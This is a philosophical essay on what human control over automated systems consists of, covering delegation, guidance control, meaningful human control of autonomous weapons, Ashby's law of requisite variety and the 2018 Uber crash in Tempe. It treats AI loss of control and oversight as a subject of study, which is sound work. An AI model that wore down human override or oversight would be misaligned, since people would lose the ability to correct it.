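Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio allow that people may argue about their intuitions here, and claim only that their description is plausible. They could also reply that guarding the door was just a means to guarding the money. This reply can be put in the terms of *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can have control at one level and lack it at another. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues are mainly interested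 in people who lose control of a lower-level task but keep control of what matters more to them. The guard's case is the reverse, because she controlled the door but could not reliably protect the money.

The man who can't play tennis is a better example, because he attends to the thing he can't control. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Responsibility and the illusion of control* (2015) describes a better one still, the buttons at some pedestrian crossings that have no effect on the traffic lights but give the people who press them a feeling of control. Someone who presses such a button does everything a pedestrian can do to control the lights, but has no control over them.

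A critic could still insist that the pedestrian is only *trying* to control the lights, because nobody can be controlling something without having control over it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio could answer that they use "controlling" for the effort, whether or not it succeeds. Step 1 then becomes rather obvious, but it still explains why a promise to keep a human in the loop guarantees so little, since it is only a promise of an activity.

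The walker matters more to Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio than the guard does, because premise 2 is that control requires controlling. Walking shows that control doesn't require conscious attention, but not that people can have control when nothing is doing the controlling, because a walker's inner ear, muscles and nervous system adjust her balance at every step. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio could readily accept this, since somebody still cleans the offices when a company outsources its cleaning. But then a person who has control without controlling depends on something else to do the controlling, and her control is only as reliable as that thing.

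Ryle's mountaineer also doesn't fit the argument neatly. Ryle credits the mountaineer, who pays close attention, with "some degree of skill and judgement", and describes ordinary walking as blind habit. So paying less attention is not always a sign of greater mastery. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio could reply that the mountaineer leaves much of his balance to his body so that he can attend to the ice. That is probably true, but the person on the pavement also has attention in reserve, and will start to watch her steps if the pavement turns icy. This may be part of why it seems right to say that she controls her steps even when she isn't thinking about them. Some machines make it harder for their users to take over again when they need to.

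### Bodies and machines

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio consider two objections to extending the argument from bodies to machines. The first is that a drone may short-circuit and go astray in a way that nothing in the body can. The second is that people seem to know their own bodies in a way they don't know any device.

They reply, first, that nobody can draw a principled line between a person's body and external technology. Their example is Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with an antenna in his skull that lets him hear colours. It is hard to say whether the antenna is part of his body or a tool, but a distinction can have hard cases and still be real, just as day differs from night even though dusk is hard to classify.

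Defenders of the capacity view also reply that bodies malfunction too, and that machines may do so more predictably because people designed them. This reply works better for a light sensor than for neural networks, which their own developers may not understand.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's last reply is that people can be as ignorant of themselves as of machines. They mention Freudian slips and experiments on "priming", in which participants who read words associated with old age walked more slowly without knowing why. People can learn about such influences by reading the research, much as they can learn about a drone by reading its manual. Because researchers dispute whether priming experiments replicate, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio rely on them only if the findings are sound. Even if they are, people have other ways of knowing about their bodies besides reading. A walker feels a stone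 in her shoe at once, whereas a drone's operator learns of a fault only if a sensor detects it. This is a difference of degree, so it is compatible with their claim that there is no difference in kind.

A more serious problem for the analogy is whose competence has grown. The tennis player can stop watching her racket because *she* has become a better player. A traveller in Japan who orders dinner with a translation app gets a meal that she couldn't have ordered herself, but her Japanese is no better, and she can't tell whether the app has translated her question about peanuts correctly. In 2014 Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio treated delegation as a sign of increased competence in both kinds of case. But in the corridor it is the lighting system that is better at the job. They could reply that the traveller and her app together are more competent than the traveller alone. That is true, but having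 the app doesn't make her any better at correcting its mistakes.

The collapse of Barings Bank in 1995 shows that people can delegate a practice without having mastered it. Spinellis recounts that the trader Nick Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and its back office, and that it was unclear who was supposed to supervise him. He concealed his losses until they brought down the 230-year-old bank. The inquiry found that the managers had failed to understand the activity they had delegated, and did not blame delegation itself. Since they had delegated it to a person, the case supports Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's view that machines pose no special problem of principle.

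A program also differs from a person's legs in that someone else has a commercial interest in it. The company that supplies it can change it overnight, and may have reasons to make it serve the company rather than the user. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio accept that conscious control is preferable where outsiders might take over a person's behaviour and turn it against her. They apply this to people who act automatically as well as to machines, but a program that updates itself over the internet seems much more exposed to such interference than a habit does.

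### Better results and more control

The stronger claim, that delegation may increase control, is open to the objection that it confuses better results with more control. Imagine a woman whose guardian manages her money far better than she ever did. Her bills are paid, her savings grow, and she lives in a house she likes. But nobody asks what she wants and she can't dismiss the guardian, so she has no control over her money, even though the results are better.

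Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio did not discuss this case when they set out the stronger claim, but they could answer it with their own example of the university administrators. The staff would have no control over lights that the administrators imposed, even if the lights suited them perfectly. The same is true of the woman and her guardian. So Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio do not equate control with good results. They could say that better results add to control only when the person already has a say. An archer who hits the target more often has more control over her arrows, because she chose the target. This answer is supported by Chin and colleagues' definition, which requires a person in control to be able to set goals as well as achieve them, because the guardian leaves the woman no goals to set.

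This saves the stronger claim but narrows it. In his drones essay, Di Nucci argues that delegating increases people's control because the delegate is better placed to exercise it than they are. The guardian is also better placed to exercise control. A good delegate adds to a person's control only if that person keeps some hold over the delegate, which may be harder the better the delegate is.

Kerr and Millar (2012), in *Delegation, Relinquishment and Responsibility*, describe this kind of delegation differently. They discuss Watson, which IBM developed into a medical expert after it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and argue that people will soon have to decide whether to "relinquish some control to expert robots". Suppose a hospital adopts a program that diagnoses patients more accurately than its doctors do. The doctors may still overrule it, but if they are usually wrong when they disagree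 with it, the hospital has a good reason to tell them to stop. Di Nucci could say that the hospital now has more control over disease, while Kerr and Millar could say that the doctors have relinquished control over diagnosis. Both descriptions can be true, because they are about different people and different things.

The office lights likewise give the department more control over its energy use but leave the person reading in the corridor with less control over whether she can see the page. There is no common scale for comparing the gain with the loss, so the stronger claim makes sense only when it specifies who has more control, and over what. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio allow for something like this when they suggest that what counts as control may depend on the context.

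Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio require people to have overall control over the system that does the work. Chin and colleagues do not require this, and ask how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about, such as its food supply, even without direct control over AI. Suppose the guardian begins to ask the woman every week what she wants, and reliably provides it, though she still can't dismiss him. She now sets goals and achieves them, so by Chin and colleagues' definition she seems to be in control of her money. She is not in control by Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's standard, because she could do nothing if he stopped asking.

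## What a capacity for control consists of

Whether the woman with the attentive guardian controls her money depends on what someone with control must be able to do. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio left this open, saying they were not offering a full account of control. But anyone who claims that automation has taken a capacity away, or that it hasn't, needs to know what the capacity is. There are at least four accounts of it, and whether a machine counts as under control can depend on which one is used.

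### Frankfurt's coasting driver

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt asked how the things people do differ from the things that merely happen in their bodies. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen. This movement serves a purpose and adjusts to the light, but it isn't something she does, because she doesn't guide it the way she guides her hand when she reaches for a lamp.

Frankfurt gave the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill by gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and may never adjust either. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is prepared to intervene if necessary and can do so more or less effectively.

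A person therefore guides a movement if she is ready and able to correct it. If the brakes and steering had failed at the top of the hill, the driver would not have been guiding the car, even if it had taken the same path and he had felt just as content. A driver who has fallen asleep isn't guiding the car either, even if the brakes work.

A person controls her steps even when she walks without thinking. Her body corrects her balance automatically, but this can't be what gives her control, because her pupils also adjust to the light automatically and nobody would say that she controls them. Frankfurt could explain the difference by saying that she can take over her steps but not her pupils. Similarly, when cruise control gives the engine more power on a climb, the correction is no more the driver's doing than the widening of her pupils. She guides the car's speed only because she can brake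 or accelerate herself.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defended an account of action in this spirit. He argued against the theory that a movement is an action if the person's beliefs and desires cause it. Donald Davidson had described a problem case for that theory, in which a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought so unnerves the climber that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose, because he had no control over his hands. Di Nucci argued that philosophers should stop trying to rescue the causal theory from such cases and start from the intuition that control is what identifies agency. The chapter on robots that he and Santoni de Sio published a year later seems to apply this idea to machines.

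But the coasting driver only partly supports their reply. He isn't steering, but he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he must be noticing them. If he stopped noticing, he would not know when to intervene and would hardly count as ready to. Since monitoring is a form of controlling, the example shows that people can have control without intervening, but not that they can have it without doing any controlling. Di Nucci could reply that the monitoring need not be conscious, but for machines this works only if something draws the user's attention to a fault as reliably as a stumble alerts a walker.

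Frankfurt's phrase "more or less effectively" also leaves open how quickly the person must be able to act. A driver can brake in a second, whereas the university staff can change their corridor lights only at a meeting. But the person must be able to act before it is too late to make a correction.

### The driving-school car

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza questioned whether people need the power to make things go differently. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they describe a learner driver, Sally, in a car with two sets of controls. The instructor is happy to let her steer as long as she turns right. Sally decides to turn right and does so, and the instructor does nothing. If she had started to go anywhere else, he would have used his controls to turn the car right.

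Fischer and Ravizza say that Sally has *guidance control* of the car, since she is the one who steers it to the right. She lacks *regulative control*, which would also include the power to make it go somewhere else. They argue that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. If it was wrong to turn right, Sally is to blame, even though the car would have gone right whatever she did.

Guidance control has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit, must be the person's own. For Fischer and Ravizza, this means that she has come to see herself as answerable for what she does when she acts from it. A process that a neurosurgeon had secretly implanted in her would not qualify. Second, the process must respond to reasons. The person must be able to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and there must be at least some circumstances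 in which she would act on a good reason to do otherwise. If Sally had heard that the road on the right was flooded, she would have tried to go straight on. The instructor would have stopped her, but this doesn't count against her having guidance control, because he is not part of the process by which she actually decided.

Frankfurt's "guidance" and Fischer and Ravizza's "guidance control" are easy to confuse. Frankfurt's driver has to be able to intervene, whereas Sally has guidance control even though she cannot change where the car is going. Frankfurt inspired both ideas. In a 1969 paper, he imagined a man, Jones, who does something on his own initiative, unaware that another man, Black, would have made him do it if he had hesitated. Jones seems responsible for what he did, although he could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci argued in a paper on Frankfurt that this example works only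 if we reject Frankfurt's later account of action as guidance. If acting requires the power to intervene, it is unclear whether Jones acted at all, because Black would have overruled him.

One solution is to separate the power to keep a process on course from the power to change its course. Sally can correct for a gust of wind during her right turn, even though she can't turn left. The supervisor of an automated warehouse may be similar if he can clear a jammed conveyor belt but needs permission from head office to stop it. He has enough power to satisfy Frankfurt's account on this generous reading, but no override.

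The capacity version of the loss-of-control argument is about regulative control. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, people can lose this kind of control and still be responsible for what happens. But people also want control for reasons other than responsibility. For example, a passenger who needs to get to the station on the left is not helped by knowing that Sally is responsible for turning right.

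Not everyone accepts that guidance control is enough even for responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes* (Taylor, 2010) argues against Fischer and Ravizza's conditions as an account of direct responsibility, which does not derive from something the person did earlier. A drunk driver's responsibility is usually indirect. He may be unable to respond to reasons by the time he crashes, but he was able to when he decided to drink before driving. People who start a machine and walk away may likewise be indirectly responsible for its effects.

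The instructor resembles a human on the loop, since he can take over but doesn't. By Frankfurt's standard, the car moves under his guidance as long as he is ready to use his controls. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, the turn comes from Sally's own decision. If a computer program replaced Sally, it would not see itself as answerable for anything, and the process that steered the car would not be the instructor's own either. Fischer and Ravizza were writing about human actions, so their account must be extended before it can apply to such a car.

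### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, and many governments and scholars had taken up the phrase, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant, so engineers had no way to design for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied such a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first explain why having a human in the loop isn't enough for meaningful control. The person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the most morally important ones. She may also have too little information or too few options, for example if her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Even if her choices make a real difference, she may lack meaningful control because she can't respond properly in the circumstances or doesn't know what the system can do. Criminal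 responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so it would be unfair to hold someone responsible who lacked them, and courts might refuse to do so.

They chose Fischer and Ravizza's theory partly because it bases responsibility on responding to reasons, not on a special human power to escape causal influences. On this theory, a person can hand a decision to a machine and still be responsible for it. If responsibility depended on such a special power, one might think that handing over the decision would end it.

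Their account sets two conditions, both of which a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The *tracing* condition requires that it always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of it. Tracking corresponds roughly to Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process respond to reasons, and tracing to their requirement that the process be the person's own.

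In a fatal crash in 2016, a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for a piece of sky. The driver had a very strong reason not to hit the truck, but the car did not respond to that reason, so the tracking condition failed. The driver had a steering wheel and a brake throughout, so a person can have an override and still lack meaningful human control.

A system can also satisfy both conditions when nobody is able to intervene. An airbag responds to the relevant fact, a collision, for a reason that its designers and the driver share. If the designers also understand what it does and answer for it, it can meet both conditions, because tracking concerns how a system behaves rather than what people can do to it. Santoni de Sio took a different position with Di Nucci in 2014, when the staff's control over their lights depended on their power to undo the arrangement. That earlier view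 could still be right, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions as necessary but don't claim that there are no others.

Both conditions are hard to apply. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, points out that a system can track the relevant reasons only if someone has worked out which reasons are relevant, and no designer can foresee them all. The designer of a lift may think of fire and overloading but not of a passenger who can't bear to be shut in with a stranger's dog. Kuilman also argues that tracing cannot rest only on who caused an outcome and who knew about it. Technology often encourages people to act in a certain way without forcing them, and causes and knowledge don't settle whether the designer or the user should answer for the result, so people also need rules for assigning responsibility.

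Another question is whose reasons the system should track. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that tracking can help decide who is responsible only if reasons are agent-relative, meaning that one person can have a reason that another lacks. For example, a father has a reason to pay for his daughter's education that strangers do not share. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, hold instead that everyone ultimately has the same reasons. On that view, a machine that tracks the reasons of the person who deployed it also tracks everyone else's, so tracking can't show that this person in particular is in control. If reasons are agent-relative, however, a bank and its loan applicants may have different reasons, and software that tracks the bank's is under the bank's control but not the applicants'.

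### Wood's thermostat

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F (about 22°C), after which it adjusts the heating or air conditioning without him. A colleague with a medical condition is coming for a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't respond to moral reasons, only to the temperature. Wood concludes that people can have meaningful control over systems that do not track their moral reasons.

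Wood also considers a cleverer thermostat, since an ordinary one might seem too simple to need meaningful human control. Its sensors detect how warm he feels, and it uses machine learning to allow for his clothes and the sunshine through the window. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room to keep him comfortable, which harms his colleague. Wood insists that he still has control of the thermostat, even if he can change the settings only early in the morning. His failure is that he neglected his duty to his colleague, perhaps because he forgot.

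Wood accepts Fischer and Ravizza's idea that control involves responding to reasons. But while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the machine to respond to people's moral reasons, Wood thinks it is enough if the person who sets the machine can respond to them. They could answer that the thermostat and the man who sets it should be judged together. But then the heating would be under meaningful human control only on days when he remembers his colleague. It seems more natural to say that he has control every day and sometimes uses it badly.

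Still, Wood's example shows that he controls the thermostat, but not that he controls whether his colleague falls ill. In another example, he says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has no meaningful control over where each bullet lands, but clearly has control over the gun. He adds that anyone who disagreed would have to say that people lose control of their weapons whenever the wind blows.

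In *Autonomy*, Wheeler draws on Daniel Dennett's point that people can control a thing without controlling every force that acts on it. A skilled footballer can't control the wind, but he can allow for it, or even use it, when he takes a free kick. Similarly, a marksman who allows for the wind controls where the bullet goes, while someone who fires blindly does not. We can therefore deny that the second shooter has meaningful control without claiming that control requires calm weather.

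If people are supposed to control only the device, Wood is right that tracking is too strict a condition, since a person can control a thermostat that responds to no moral reasons. But campaigners wanted meaningful human control because of what weapons do to people, and a person who controls only the device may be unable to prevent that harm. Wood uses his conclusion to defend weapons that people control only through limits they set in advance, and for that he has to show that people control more than the device.

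### Setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues start from what people want rather than from machines or blame. Power over things is not what matters most, since a farmer who can't cook will go hungry however good his harvest is. They define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. This excludes goals that would be met anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting the sun to come up. Someone who wins the lottery was not in control of winning either, because she could not have done it reliably.

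On the view that control is a capacity, the *entity* that sets a goal is distinct from the *system* it uses to achieve it. An entity may be a person, a company or a country, and it may be part of its own system, as a teacher is part of the method she uses to teach her class. An entity has to meet four requirements to be in control, and it loses some control if it fails any of them.

The first part of this capacity is the ability to set goals and change them. Someone looking for a job may apply elsewhere after a rejection, or may decide to retire early. If she could not drop a goal that had become hopeless, she would have lost some control, even if she were very good at writing applications. The version of Wood's thermostat that he can change only early in the morning has the same fault, because its goal is fixed for the rest of the day.

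The second requirement is a working control loop, in which the system repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes and senses the result. In a heated office, a thermometer measures the temperature, the thermostat's rule determines whether to heat the room, and the boiler supplies the heat. If any one of these fails, the loop breaks. The decision also has to rest on a good model of whatever the system is meant to influence. A rule that turned the boiler up when the room was already hot would be useless, however accurate the thermometer.

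The system must also have *requisite variety*, which means enough capacity to deal with whatever might disturb it. A heating system lacks this if its boiler can heat the office on a mild day but not in a blizzard. It also lacks this if its thermostat measures the temperature only once a year, however powerful the boiler is.

The last requirement is that the goals of the parts fit the goal of the whole. A delivery company depends on its drivers, who have goals of their own. It doesn't matter to the company if a driver wants to learn the guitar in his spare time, but it matters a great deal if he would rather finish early than deliver the last ten parcels. The company can't set his goals for him, but it can offer a bonus or impose rules. It may lose some variety this way, because a driver who has to follow a fixed route can't avoid a closed road. Chin and colleagues think that giving someone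 more freedom to deal with surprises often also gives him more freedom to pursue other goals.

They also express the definition as a function. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" if goal *g* is plausible and system *s* reliably achieves it. An entity is in control *of g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". It is in control *without qualification* if *f* is "yes" for every goal it sets, paired with the system it uses. An entity can therefore be in control of one goal but not of another, even when the second goal is part of the first. For example, a shepherd with a good dog can move the flock into a pen without being able to direct each sheep.

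A problem with this definition is that people can get more "yes" answers by wanting less, as well as by improving their systems. A prisoner who has learned to want only what the prison provides would seem to be in control of her life. Chin and colleagues would probably say that she has lost control over setting goals, since they count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure. But then somebody has to decide which goals are productive. In the earlier example of reverse adaptation, the school that starts to teach whatever its marking machine can mark sets its own goals and achieves them, and its head teacher may think them very productive.

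### Ashby's law in numbers

Requisite variety is the part of the definition that people can calculate. The idea comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The "variety" of a set is the number of different things in it, and Ashby's law relates the variety of a controller's responses to the variety of disturbances it must handle.

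Suppose a bank's lending software produces 12 kinds of faulty case, and the employee who reviews them has 3 possible responses: approve the loan, refuse it, or ask for more documents. Suppose also that any two kinds of fault lead to different outcomes if she responds to them in the same way.

With 12 kinds of fault and 3 responses, she has to use at least one response for 4 or more kinds of fault, because using each for only 3 would cover only 9. By assumption, different kinds of fault that get the same response lead to different outcomes, so at least 12/3 = 4 kinds of outcome remain, however she matches responses to faults. There may be more than 4, since the three responses might lead to different sets of outcomes. With 6 responses the minimum would fall to 2, and she would need 12 to make every case end in the same way.

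Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a more general formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses, and V(E) that of the outcomes. The example divides, but the formula subtracts because it measures variety in logarithms. In bits (logarithms to base 2), 12 faults have a variety of about 3.58 and 3 responses about 1.58. The difference is 2 bits, which corresponds to 4 outcomes. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects the law with Claude Shannon's theorem about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message. A controller's range of responses limits the variety it can remove, much as a channel's capacity limits the errors it can correct.

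The last term, K, stands for buffering, which reduces variety without any response from the controller. Thick walls buffer a house by evening out the temperature before the heating has to react. In the bank, suppose the 12 kinds of fault fall into 6 pairs, and the two faults in each pair always have the same effect. K is then 1 bit, and the minimum number of outcomes falls from 4 to 2.

In their Principia Cybernetica entry, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn cite buffering as a reason to reject a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances. They point out that a bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, and that these are usually enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment. Chin and colleagues come close to the popular version when they write that a system's variety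 must meet the variety of its environment.

The assumption about faults and outcomes matters just as much, and it is often false. One response may fix many different faults, as restarting a computer often does. If the employee could switch off the lending software, she would need only that one response for all 12 kinds of fault, because they would all end in the same outcome, with the software off and nobody refused by mistake. So Ashby's law does not show that people can't control machines more complicated than themselves. But switching off the software achieves only the goal of stopping mistaken refusals. The applicants still need decisions, and to decide each case correctly, the employee may need many more responses than she has.

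Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's *intrinsic variety*, which is what it can do, from its *effective variety*, which is what it will do. If the employee's manager tells her to refuse every loan that the software refuses, she still has 3 responses in theory but only 1 in practice. Ashby's law concerns the responses that people actually use, so under the original assumption all 12 outcomes remain.

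A controller can also fall behind when its environment becomes more varied. Chin and colleagues mention courts that receive large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence and journals that receive fake research papers. The judges and editors may be as able as before but have more to deal with. Unlike HAL's crew, they can lose control without any machine gaining it.

### Who controlled the car in Tempe?

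In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was in autonomous mode with a safety driver on board. According to Wheeler's summary of the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, and the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. About one second before the impact, it calculated that an emergency stop was needed. But the car did not brake, because Uber's engineers had not allowed the software to make emergency stops. They feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking system.

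The safety driver had a working brake and about six seconds to use it. Investigators concluded that she had been distracted by her phone, so she was able to intervene but not ready to. By Frankfurt's standard, she was not guiding the car in those seconds, although she may have been guiding it earlier in the journey. The engineers could not have intervened at all, so nobody was guiding the car when it hit Herzberg.

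On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the engineers may have had guidance control over the collision, even though they were in an office far away. The safety driver could have made the car do something else, but the process that steered it was not her own. The engineers had disabled the emergency braking for a reason, and would presumably have left it on if they had seen a stronger reason to. Fischer and Ravizza allow that people can have guidance control over the consequences of their actions if the consequences depend on the actions in the right way. With emergency braking, the car would probably at least have slowed down.

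On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the car was not under meaningful human control. It failed the tracking condition because everyone involved had a reason not to hit a pedestrian, and the car didn't respond to that reason even after its software had calculated that it should brake. It may well have satisfied the tracing condition, since people at Uber knew that it could not make an emergency stop and had decided to rely on the driver. On this account, someone can be to blame for the car's behaviour even though nobody had meaningful control over it.

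Under Chin and colleagues' definition, whether Uber was in control depends on the goal. Uber was in control of its goal that the car not brake for imaginary obstacles, but not of the goal of avoiding pedestrians, because the control loop could sense and decide but could not intervene. The car had enough intrinsic variety, since its brakes worked, but Uber's settings reduced its effective variety.

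Suppose the safety driver had been watching the road and had braked in time. She would have been guiding the car by Frankfurt's standard, and she and the car together would have responded to the reason not to hit Herzberg. Uber would also have had a complete control loop, with the driver as part of it. Now suppose Uber had left the emergency braking on and sent the car out empty, and the car reliably stopped for pedestrians. Uber would be in control of both its goals, and the car could satisfy both tracking and tracing. But by Frankfurt's standard nobody would be guiding the car, because nobody could correct it if it failed to stop.

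## How much control must be kept when a task is delegated

A driverless car that reliably stops for pedestrians might still fail one day, with nobody able to correct it. Whether that matters depends on how much control people must keep over a machine that works well. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio require people to keep overall control, but they say what counts as overall control depends on the task. For example, a vote at a department meeting is enough control over corridor lights, but armed drones require more.

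### The leader without a shut-down button

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio imagine a political leader who has a say in the decision to hand military tasks to autonomous drones, much as the staff do in the decision about their lights. But she has no button to shut the drones down. They think she may be responsible for what the drones do even though she can't be said to control them, or at least "not anymore".

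Her responsibility would be indirect, since it comes from an earlier decision that she did control. People can also control something without being to blame for it because they have a justification, as a surgeon does for the cuts she makes.

Timing may explain why the leader needs a button and the staff don't. If the corridor lights stay on all night, the department wastes a little electricity until it next meets. A drone that has selected the wrong target may fire within minutes, and changing the policy afterwards can prevent only the next mistake. Being able to reverse a decision later is enough unless the harm is quick and permanent, in which case people need an override. The staff would need one too if the lights began to flicker and a colleague had epilepsy.

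The words "not anymore" are a partial concession to the other side, because they mean that the leader had control before she delegated and doesn't have it now. This is compatible with the claim that delegation *need* not reduce control, but it is an example of what defenders of the capacity version fear.

### Kenneth Parks and the two risks

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also accept that people sometimes need direct conscious control, and discuss the case of Kenneth Parks. Early on 24 May 1987, Parks drove 20 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house in Ontario and let himself in with a key they had given him. He killed his mother-in-law and seriously injured his father-in-law. He argued in his defence that he had been sleepwalking throughout. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

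Mastering a practice is not enough for control. A person also has to be able to notice where the practice is taking him and stop. In the 2014 chapter, a walker controls her steps because she has mastered walking. Parks had mastered driving long before that night, yet it would be odd to say he was in control of the journey.

Direct control is needed partly because the "scripts" behind people's automatic behaviour may conflict with their general goals. A harmless example is a man who sets out for the airport on a Saturday and absent-mindedly takes the turning for his office. The case of Parks, who had no apparent motive, seems to be another example, with terrible consequences. A machine's program may also conflict with its users' goals, as in Wiener's bottle factory.

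However, direct control could not have helped Parks, because he was asleep. A man who knows he sleepwalks can protect other people only in advance, for example by handing someone his car keys before bed. So the case illustrates the danger of losing conscious control, but the remedy it suggests is a limit set beforehand.

Parks is also an imperfect model for people who delegate, because he never chose to hand anything over. Santoni De Sio (2014), in *Action, responsibility, culpability*, asked whether Parks was morally culpable despite the acquittal. *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility* denies that he acted involuntarily and treats him as marginally responsible, meaning that some of the usual responses to a wrongdoer are appropriate but others aren't. It distinguishes him from a drunk driver, who is indirectly responsible, and from small children, animals and machines, whose bad actions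 people may disapprove of without holding them responsible. The leader is more like the drunk driver than like Parks, since she made her decision while fully able to think about it.

The other risk is takeover by outsiders, which direct control of a machine can increase. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or use to send its own commands. A drone that needs no link after launch doesn't have this weakness. The leader's shut-down button does, because anyone who steals access to it can use it too. Reducing the two risks can therefore require opposite designs.

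### Decisions that people should keep

People might instead limit delegation by the kind of decision involved. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor responded to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had argued that computers should not do certain jobs, such as a judge's, even if they could. Moor thought a computer's competence was an empirical question, to be settled by its record and by the justification people could give for its decisions. He wanted people to keep the decisions about their basic goals and values.

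Moor also considered a rule that computers should never make decisions people cannot override. He did not accept it as a general rule, because human interference may do more harm than the computer's mistakes. In a skid, for example, anti-lock brakes release and reapply many times a second, and a panicking driver who could switch them off would usually do worse.

Brakes also show that timing alone doesn't determine who needs an override. A skid happens quickly and its effects may be permanent, but the driver reacts too slowly to do better than the machine. An override is worth having only if somebody could use it well. If nobody could, people have to rely on limits set in advance or not use the machine.

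Moor's exception for basic goals fits the definition of delegation, since a person who delegates keeps the goal. But pursuing a goal also involves value judgments. Suppose a hospital uses a program to schedule operations to shorten waiting times. Each week, the program's schedule may settle hundreds of questions such as whether a child's hernia operation should come before a pensioner's hip operation. The managers have kept their goal of shorter waits, but they haven't decided which patients should wait longer to achieve it.

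In *Computers in Control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik asked when it is rational to transfer authority to a computer and when it is irresponsible. He thought people could reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether a person's or a machine's, but could not reasonably give up what he called background oversight. They had to be ready to check, at least periodically, that the expert was doing what they had authorised, and to revoke its authority if it wasn't. For example, a patient can take the pills her doctor prescribes without studying pharmacology, but she should see another doctor if the pills make her worse.

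This standard amounts to reversal with regular checks. The staff could meet it by checking the department's electricity bill once a year. The leader might also meet it by reviewing every mission and grounding the drones after a bad one, although she couldn't recall a drone in flight. She would then have transferred authority responsibly by Kuflik's standard, but she wouldn't control the drones by Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's. Kuflik's "periodically" doesn't specify how often she must check, and if a drone can do something unforgivable between reviews, no schedule will be frequent enough.

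Kuflik also warned that people magnify their own fallibility if they rely on computers so much that they lose touch with the experience that went into programming them. The reviews may then get worse over the years, even if they take place on time.

Another of his limits, unrelated to risk, is that people should do some things themselves, such as choosing a present for a friend or solving the daily crossword. A program might choose a better present, but part of what the friend values is that someone thought about her. This is a reason to do a few tasks oneself, but it doesn't support the direct-control premise. A giver who uses the program gives up taking part in the choice, but she still controls what her friend receives because she can reject any present it suggests.

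### Limits set before launch

Kuflik allows checks to be occasional but still assumes that people can withdraw a machine's authority. Wood, by contrast, argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon even if they can't guide or stop it after deploying it.

Wood criticizes the demand for human control over every individual attack, made by campaign groups such as Article 36, which coined the phrase "meaningful human control". He calls it a ban in disguise. The demand would rule out existing systems that shoot down incoming missiles, which often work without a human in or on the loop. It might even rule out a simple shell that scatters several warheads, because the gunner can't foresee the exact conditions in which each will land.

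On Wood's account, control comes from narrowing what the weapon can do. The hardware sets some limits. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. The people who deploy it add others by choosing where and when to use it and by setting it to switch off after, say, an hour. They also set the criteria it uses to select targets.

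Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, sound and ground-vibration sensors. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Someone who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it only at night, when enemy tanks may be moving but farmers are asleep. She can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, or give it a list of markings that identify objects it must never strike. On soft ground, where a tank may cause little vibration, she might switch off the vibration sensor so the weapon doesn't miss real targets.

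None of this puts her in or on the loop in the usual sense. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *firing loop*, in which the weapon applies its rules, and the *policy loop*, in which people decide those rules. He thinks people need to be in only the policy loop to have meaningful control.

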